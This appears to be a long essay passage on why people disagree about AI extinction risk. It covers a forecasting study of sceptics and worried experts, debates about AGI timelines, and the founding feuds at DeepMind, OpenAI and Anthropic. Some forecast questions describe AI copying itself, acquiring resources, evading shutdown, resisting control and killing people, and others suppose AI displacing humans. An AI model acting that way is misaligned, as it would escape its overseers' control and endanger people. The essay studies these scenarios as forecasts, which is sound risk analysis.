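Eleven participants, whom the researchers called sceptics, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, but most expected very capable AI. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

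All the participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them questioned AI-risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

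| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's forecasts changed only slightly, and little of that change was due to the sceptics. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

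Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's account of the opposing case closely matched what the other group wrote. Disagreements on other subjects can also persist when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done so and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The institute's researchers published their study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

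### What could change their minds by 2030

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for more careful, hour-long forecasts. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person's risk forecast would be if the event didn't happen.

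One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who were typical of the cross-group pairs on this question. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%.

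Blake thought the finding had a 15% chance and Yael thought it had 31.5%. If it happened, Blake's risk forecast would barely move, to 0.22%, while Yael's would rise to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it didn't happen, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Averaging the pair's odds gives the finding a 22% chance, which makes the smaller gap more likely. By the researchers' calculation the expected gap is 21.48 points, about 5% less than before. (A plain weighted average of these figures gives about 21.7 points. The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably accounts for the difference.)

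Yael can't expect the answer to lower her forecast on average, because if she did, she should already have lowered it. In the plain average, the gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does, and the combined odds fall between his and hers. So the 5% roughly measures how much of their disagreement about 2100 comes from their different expectations about this one event by 2030.

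The groups' median forecasts on other questions suggest why such near-term expectations explained so little.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a coding milestone by 2030 | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| AI-controlled robotics can assemble a complex model car from instructions by 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
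| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI in coding and mathematics. But they expected much less of AI in robotics and the wider economy, and thought it much less likely to resist control.

Several things could make 5% an underestimate. Nobody forecast how their views would change if several surprising events happened together, which might matter far more than any single event. Someone who starts at 0.1% also can't consistently expect a large change, since a more than 10% chance of ending up above 1% would imply a higher starting figure. The researchers may also have missed better questions. The conditional forecasts were unstable too. One question imagined AI killing large and growing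 numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such events at 37% when given ten minutes, but at 17% when given about an hour, which was below the group's starting forecast.

Trust may have been a bigger obstacle to agreement than any forecast. Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group's most informative question was whether prominent researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI pursue its designers' aims, would halve their estimates of the risk. That would not change the median sceptic's estimate at all. The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics relied on base rates and doubted long chains of theory, while the concerned participants thought precedents were a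 poor guide to something as new as AI smarter than people.

### The next thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, whether AI caused them by itself or through human misuse. The groups' forecasts were much closer on these questions.

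| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up because each figure is a separate median.)

The sceptics expected harm from AI to come later than the concerned group did, and also to be less severe. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. With a wider range of harms and the same deadline, the ratio fell to less than five, but the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the period as well cut the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure, but only 0.02% to AI deliberately causing extinction by then, compared with the concerned group's 12%.

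The groups' timelines differed most on what would happen after AGI. Both groups strongly expected that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. AI that can do 95% of cognitive tasks may still need people for the rest, as self-driving cars did for years. AI may take much longer to gain physical skills than mental ones, and it would need physical skills to control resources. Businesses and governments may not deploy powerful AI even when they have it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median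 concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through people or computer systems without needing robots, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up further AI research.

The 405-year gap shouldn't be read purely as a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The question doesn't specify whether people count as displaced if they follow the advice of loyal AI systems or gradually merge with machines, and some participants didn't regard displacement as bad. A person who expects AI to remain a tool will give a late date, or none, however fast the technology improves. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the arrival of AI far beyond human ability in every relevant domain as one of several main differences, along with how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

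### Is the dispute still about timelines?

Ajeya Cotra thinks timing explains more of the disagreement. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she argues that the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines", even though many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect AGI within ten years. She suspects that these people don't expect AI to transform the physical world until long after that.

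Cotra asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, spacecraft and other physical technology. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. In the fast view, AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within months, and centuries' worth of technological progress follows in months or less. In the view specialists call slow, AI must first automate factories and chip-making as well as research, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She thinks most people who doubt the risk expect AI only to speed up research somewhat, or to keep progress going at its usual rate.

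A six-month lead in AI could give a country total military superiority if it brought centuries of progress in weapons, but would matter far less if it brought only six months' worth. A slowdown looks more attractive to someone who thinks it would give society a year or two to adjust to one century's worth of technology before the next century's worth arrived. Someone who expects ordinary progress would see mainly its drawbacks.

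In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Cotra described the history each side cites. People who expect slow effects point out that rich economies have grown at about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, and that electricity, television and computers produced no visible jump. People who expect fast effects look back ten thousand years. Cotra said growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and accelerated because more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. AI and robots that could build more AI and robots might restart that process. Cotra also had the impression, not based on measurement, that people's views on risk follow how much they expect AI to speed up science.

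In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argue about AI that could run its own mines, factories and robots without human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never happen.

The 2023 study supports part of Cotra's argument. The two groups gave similar odds for powerful AI this century, and the sceptics attributed their calm partly to robotics, slow adoption and tasks that would still need people. But the researchers asked about powerful AI by 2100, so someone who expected it in 2035 could give the same odds as someone who expected it in 2090. The groups may not have shared a short timeline, so the result can't show how people who do share one come to disagree.

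The growth question comes closer to testing whether the dispute is mostly about the speed of AI's effects. When sceptics were asked to imagine world output growing by more than 15% in a year, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. The concerned group's median under the same assumption was 26%. If speed were most of the dispute, the two medians should have been close. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this question would, on average, increase the disagreement between a typical pair.

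A defender of Cotra could fairly object that 15% growth is far slower than her fast takeoff, and that if it came in 2069 it would leave little time for a catastrophe before 2100. Six of the eleven concerned participants also thought such growth would lower the risk, and some argued that it would mean people had learned to control AI. Still, the sceptics' answer suggests that many of them would stay calm in a rapidly changing world because they doubted that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. That fits Field's later finding that beliefs about AI cluster around whether people could control it.

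This objection doesn't affect Cotra's narrower point that people who give the very earliest dates often mean a milder kind of AGI. Her point matters for the claim that accelerationists and safety advocates share a belief in imminent AGI, because an accelerationist and a safety advocate who both say 2030 may be describing different events. One may mean software that leaves economic growth at 2%, while the other may mean the last years of human control.

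### Which group has forecast better so far

Most of the 2023 cruxes won't resolve until 2030, so nobody can score them properly yet. The institute has checked forecasts from the earlier tournament, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how participants did on the 38 questions (out of 172) with known answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts' median date for it was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

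These results favour the experts on AI, but four outcomes are a small sample, and all four measure test performance, on which the two sides of the later study disagreed least. Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk, so readers can't yet use the scores to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

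Superforecasters' views of AGI may have changed since then. In the tournament, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave a 9% chance. On the institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'.

### What 22 polite people can show

The study had only 22 participants, and the initial estimates of the concerned participants alone ranged from 4% to 65%. The researchers' uncertainty analysis found that many of the apparent differences between cruxes could be due to chance. Personal connections also shaped the sample. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended concerned participants and suggested readings for the sceptics, so the study mostly tested one community's version of the case for concern.

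More importantly for the dispute over speed, few if any participants seem to have been accelerationists. The institute chose its sceptics for their low estimates of risk, but several considered even those estimates alarming. One regarded 1% as a high risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. Sceptics like these could agree on a policy with someone who puts the risk two hundred times higher, whereas an accelerationist who shared the sceptics' forecast might oppose any delay.

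The study provides little evidence about how fierce the dispute becomes elsewhere, because the institute designed it to prevent hostility. The institute picked people who seemed collaborative, paid them by the hour and had a moderator on most calls, and its staff stepped in a few times when online discussion became combative. Afterwards, 13 of the 22 participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and four said they were dissatisfied or worse. The participants did not have to decide together whether to release an AI model, and none could fire another or lobby against another's company.

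## How people worried about AGI founded companies to build it

The founders of the leading AI companies could do all of these things to one another, and some did. Several had also called AGI a threat to humanity before they started building it. Their essays and emails from the time help show how much of what they did came from expecting AGI soon, and how much came from other beliefs that people with short timelines often hold.

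### Yudkowsky changes sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, first tried to create it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knowing at once that he would spend his life bringing one about. When someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so a far greater intelligence would surely have far better ethics. He now calls this reasoning "the real wrong turn".

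Yudkowsky's early essay *Staring into the Singularity* explains why he thought the change would be abrupt. In the core of the argument, which the blogger Papworth quotes, computing speed doubles every two years when humans do the research. Once AIs as capable as humans take over, the first doubling takes two years, but the researchers are then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Together the intervals never exceed four years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in 2021, and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

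In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date his change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003. He stopped believing that intelligence produces good values by itself, which meant that a carelessly built superintelligence could be a catastrophe. He still believed in the power of intelligence, and later wrote in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that his view of it as "the lever that lifts worlds" had not changed.

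He also still thought AGI could come soon, although he became warier of naming a year. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that people should not expect a clear warning when AGI is close. In 2023 he called for governments to shut down the largest AI computing centers immediately, which would make little sense if he thought the danger was far off.

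Yudkowsky therefore moved from one end of the dispute to the other, while his expectations about timing changed much less than his view of the risk. In the earlier numerical illustration, r would rise a lot while p stayed roughly constant. His case is good evidence that believing superintelligence is near can support either position, but much of that evidence comes from recollections he wrote after he had settled on his new view.

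### DeepMind's founders and their first investors

Yudkowsky did a great deal to interest other people in AGI, both before and after he changed his mind. The philosopher Émile Torres describes some of the consequences in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, shortly before they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. After the conference, Hassabis went to Thiel's house and asked for money, and Thiel provided $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind the following year. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him that AGI could be an existential risk.

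In 2011, a year after starting a company to build AGI, Legg wrote on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In the same exchange he put the chance of roughly human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Hassabis has since said that he and his co-founders expected the project to take about twenty years.

By this estimate, AGI was more likely than not to be over ten years away when DeepMind began, so its founders did not have a short timeline by the standards of today's dispute. They did expect AGI much sooner than the highly cited researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, whose median date was 2050. Legg's forecast has been unusually stable. In November 2026 he still considered a minimal form of AGI likely before 2028.

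Believing that AGI was possible within a career probably mattered more at DeepMind than believing it was imminent. Few investors in 2010 would pay for a company whose stated purpose was AGI, and those who did came largely from the small circle that already took the idea seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get money when AGI was "extremely outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss. The same circle was also the most worried about the danger, which helps explain why the early funders of AGI included people who feared it.

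### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Altman's statements in 2015 were at least as alarming as Legg's. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Torres quotes only the first half of this remark, though the second half is also useful evidence about Altman's motives.

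On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose what became OpenAI. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to get there first. In June he suggested that the new laboratory should aim to create the first general AI and treat safety as a primary requirement. Musk agreed. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

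Altman made the race argument plainly, without saying when AGI would arrive. The argument depends on AGI being inevitable and on Google being the wrong company to own it. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could accept both points and still want to start a rival laboratory early, because catching up with Google would take many years.

In a comment that appeared briefly online in November 2014, Musk wrote that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. But when OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. So they could found OpenAI without agreeing on a short timeline, as long as they agreed that human-level AI might come early enough to justify preparing.

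Some of OpenAI's founders soon began to worry that the wrong person to control AGI could be one of their own. In September 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sent an email objecting to Musk's terms for turning OpenAI into a company. They reminded him that he was worried about Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship, and said the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk left in early 2018.

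OpenAI's charter, published that April, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they feared the last stages of development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. They said they would stop competing with another project and help it if it shared their values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI before they did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

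OpenAI's promise to help a careful competitor was supposed to end their rivalry if AGI was near. Its weakness was that OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a competitor was careful enough, and the founders had started the company because they didn't trust the competitor that was ahead. Legg's 2026 forecast suggests that some project may already meet the promise's two-year condition, at least for a modest kind of AGI, yet OpenAI still competes with everyone. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the AI companies are more afraid than ever but cannot stop, and traces this to how each of them began.

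### Why Amodei's group left

Dario Amodei had pushed for the charter's promise to stop and assist. His dispute with Altman ended with him leaving to found Anthropic. It is the best test among these cases because both men expected AGI and had described it as dangerous. Amodei told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously "at the very least as a tail risk".

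*The AGI Chronicles* (2026), by the journalist Kevin Roose, describes the break in detail. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat records, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese article about the book. The Atlantic published an excerpt in September 2026, which 龙 summarises at length in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal told the story separately, in a report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

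In 2017 Amodei set out the belief they shared in a 26-page internal paper, arguing that machine intelligence is mainly a matter of scale, so larger models would be more intelligent. His argument pushed OpenAI towards large language models, and he went on to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Former colleagues said that before OpenAI had begun training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and that this worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. Their accounts appeared in an investigation by The Information, which Z Finance translated in August 2026 as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

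That is the clearest sign in these cases of people acting on a belief that AGI might be imminent. They were wrong about GPT-3, which was nowhere near AGI, but the episode shows how belief in a short timeline can create conflict inside a company. A precaution that one group thought necessary delayed money that the whole organisation needed.

The scaling theory also made money more important, because if progress depends on model size, the date of AGI depends partly on how much computing power somebody can buy. As Musk withdrew his support, OpenAI had to find other funding, and the search led to the first serious quarrel.

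According to Hagey and Jin, an ethics adviser Amodei had hired gave a presentation in the fall of 2017 suggesting that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. This gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered resigning.

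In Roose's version, Brockman and Sutskever planned to auction AGI to governments. They reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to them that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Some such discussion fairly clearly took place, but its exact terms remain in dispute.

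Everybody in this argument believed that AGI would be powerful enough for governments to fight over, but they drew opposite conclusions from that belief. The argument depended on it, since a company selling ordinary software could hardly have had the same quarrel. A short timeline seems less essential, since Amodei would have objected to the plan just as much if AGI had been twenty years away.

#### Broken trust

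Over the next three years, mistrust became the main complaint. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei then discovered Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei began keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. According to Roose, one involved the private test of GPT-3. Altman gave Amodei a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned.

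Tech Brew reports from Amodei's notes that his most important safety demand in the negotiations over the 2019 Microsoft deal was OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a safer rival. The most likely way to keep that promise was for the rival to acquire OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft have no power to veto an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei believed that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never raised the point, and had then lied about it.

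If Amodei was right, this would be a serious breach at any company. It was worse to him because he expected AGI, and the clause was supposed to prevent a disaster. Roose reports that Amodei came to see a string of such episodes, some of them trivial, as proof that people who behaved this way should not control AGI. Someone who expected OpenAI to produce only useful software might have distrusted Altman just as much, but would have had less reason to think it mattered to the world.

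#### Commercialization and control

During the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, The Information said that Amodei and others had left because they thought OpenAI was commercializing too quickly. The timing fits this account, since OpenAI released its first commercial product in 2020 and announced Amodei's departure that December (OpenAI, 2020). In his last weeks there, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing companies that improve the world by selling products from those that work for the public good by doing safety research and dealing with AGI's dangers. He thought the best mixture was 75% public good and 25% market, so he evidently objected more to the amount of commerce at OpenAI than to commerce itself.

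The demands he made before leaving were largely about power. He wanted the safety team to have a veto over product releases, and he told Altman he would stay only if he could report directly to the board. He also said he could not work with Brockman, whom he had earlier kept off the language-model project. Z Finance's translation describes a long-standing fear that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. It's hard to separate principle from ambition here, since a person who sincerely believed his colleagues would mishandle AGI would want more authority for himself.

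Some of the quarrels had little to do with AGI. Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He also resented Brockman discussing the charter on a podcast, because Brockman had contributed less to it than he had. In a meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, another senior manager, of organising complaints to the board. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* finds plenty of evidence for the safety explanation in the Journal's reporting, but concludes that slights and power struggles also mattered.

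OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in how people remember the split. Anthropic markets itself as the safer company, so it benefits if people believe its founders left on principle. People at OpenAI have privately called the Amodeis power-hungry and accused them of warning about AI while speeding it up. Roose's interviews and documents are better evidence than either company's preferred story, but after five years, witnesses who still despise one another may remember the dispute as more bitter than it was.

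Amodei and six other leaders resigned together in December 2020. Their lawyers and OpenAI's had negotiated terms, including a period in which the new company could recruit OpenAI staff, a year without further poaching, and a promise not to disparage each other. OpenAI cut off their email and locked their laptops during the meeting where they announced their departure. The break was acrimonious, but both sides made concessions and at first kept their anger private.

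The two sides became more openly hostile after they became competitors. In 2026 Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff, and he and Altman declined to join hands when India's prime minister asked a line of technology leaders to do so for a photograph. By then both men expected AGI sooner than they had in 2020. But their companies were also worth more than $300 billion each and preparing to go public, so shorter timelines can't fully explain the hostility.

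### Did safety advocates start the race?

Torres argues that people who warned about AGI did more to start the AGI race than the accelerationists they now oppose. Torres's evidence is the sequence of events above, with Anthropic as the latest stage. Tallinn, who considers AGI the greatest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. In 2023 he and Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Four months later Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Torres thinks it plausible that there would be no AGI race without such people.

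The charge is strong where it concerns particular companies. Altman has credited Yudkowsky, partly to tease him, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies, which began as a dispute among people who all talked about safety. Even their safety research helped the industry. Amodei's team pioneered a method of training models on human feedback to keep them from giving harmful answers, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT pleasant enough for ordinary people to use.

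Torres's comparison with accelerationists is less convincing. The effective accelerationism movement appeared only in 2022, after DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. Almost everyone who took AGI seriously in 2010 had heard about its promise and its danger in the same places, so nearly any founder would count as a worrier. Torres also groups together people with very different records. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence, while Altman has spent a decade trying to build it. Torres describes Amodei as a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, but according to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), Amodei has publicly said he isn't one.

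A defender of the founders can reply that computing power, data and profit would have produced the race without them. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs to train a neural network that recognised images far better than its rivals. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were soon bidding for the three researchers, one of whom was Geoffrey Hinton. Google won, and Hinton joined it in 2013, ten years before he began warning the public about AI. Google's researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. These companies wanted better products for reasons that did not depend on the Singularity Summits.

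This reply explains why large companies would eventually build powerful AI, but it explains less well why they built such large language models when they did. Google had the transformer, more data and more computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI was the first to bet heavily on making the models bigger, partly because Amodei believed scale would lead to AGI. A company interested only in next year's revenue had less reason to make that bet in 2018. A reasonable guess is that the worried founders brought the race forward by some years and made AGI its explicit goal, though this can't be tested.

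### What the belief in near AGI explains

The founders' arguments combined several beliefs that are easy to confuse. They thought AGI was possible, that somebody would build it whatever they did, and that the first builder might gain enormous power. They were much less certain that it would come soon. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same combination in a 1993 paper by the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini argue that this belief creates pressure to compete.

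The belief that AGI is inevitable can justify founding a company even on a long timeline, as it did in Altman's email. A short timeline adds urgency, and probably did at OpenAI by 2019, when Amodei's team thought the next model might be AGI. That urgency may also explain why Amodei didn't wait for Altman to leave or for the board to act. But the founders chose whom to compete with out of mistrust, since Altman and Musk did not want Google to have AGI, and a few years later Amodei did not want Altman to have it.

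Amodei's group faced the same pressures at Anthropic that it had complained about at OpenAI. Matuschak's notes in *Anthropic AI* record that in 2022 Amodei described the founders' shared aim at OpenAI as a bet on "scaling plus safety". They made the same bet at Anthropic. Roose reports that in 2021 Amodei imagined a research laboratory of about 50 people and thought AGI would cost about $10 billion to build. Anthropic now has thousands of employees and a large commercial business, which it needs to pay for scaling. Daniela Amodei has wondered aloud whether the company might accidentally be making things worse.

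People who shared the belief did not always split up. Hassabis and Legg expected AGI early when they founded DeepMind, and Legg, at least, seriously feared it, but they still work together sixteen years later.

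## The removal of Sam Altman and the departures from OpenAI

In November 2023, three years after Amodei's group left OpenAI, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within five days it agreed to take him back. Prospect presented the episode as a debate between "doomers" and accelerationists, and ProMarket says flatly that the board acted because of safety concerns. If they are right, this is the best-known case of people who expected AGI soon fighting each other over how fast to develop it. But the directors gave a different reason at the time, and most of what they have said since supports that reason.

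### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its members were Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who owned no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples and mentioned no disagreement about safety or speed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman and quit in protest.

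Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. But the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also spoke with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the idea and that he himself was very unhappy about it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

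Murati soon moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. About 95% of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote on November 20 that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". On November 21 the board gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

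### The departures of 2024

In a message OpenAI published announcing his return, Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever. Sutskever made almost no public statements for the next five months and resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders, and posted a picture of himself with his arms around Altman and Brockman. He testified in October 2025 that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, which he named Safe Superintelligence.

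Sutskever didn't accuse OpenAI of recklessness in either explanation, but he had reasons to be tactful. He owned part of OpenAI when he resigned and still did when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week and was blunter. The team worked on keeping AI much smarter than people under human control. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He thought AGI was only a few years off, so his resignation is a fairly clear case of someone acting on a belief in short timelines.

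Rosie Campbell worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, especially the danger of a few companies controlling most of the world's AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in late 2024. Campbell could have looked for another job in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. She told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had come to focus less on research and more on products. She had also worried that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When OpenAI's lawyers asked about the company's need for computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily require it.

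Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports on an article in The Economist in which Toner and McCauley treated the loss of "senior safety-focused talent" as a bad sign for OpenAI's ability to govern itself. They called for governments to regulate AI companies, arguing that self-governance could not withstand the pressure of profit.

The departures fit the story of a conflict between safety and speed much better than the dismissal does, but it would be a mistake to use them to explain the events of November. Leike, whose complaints about safety were the most pointed, had called during the crisis for the board to resign. He and Altman fell out over priorities, but in November he evidently thought the directors were the bigger problem.

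### Boomers and doomers

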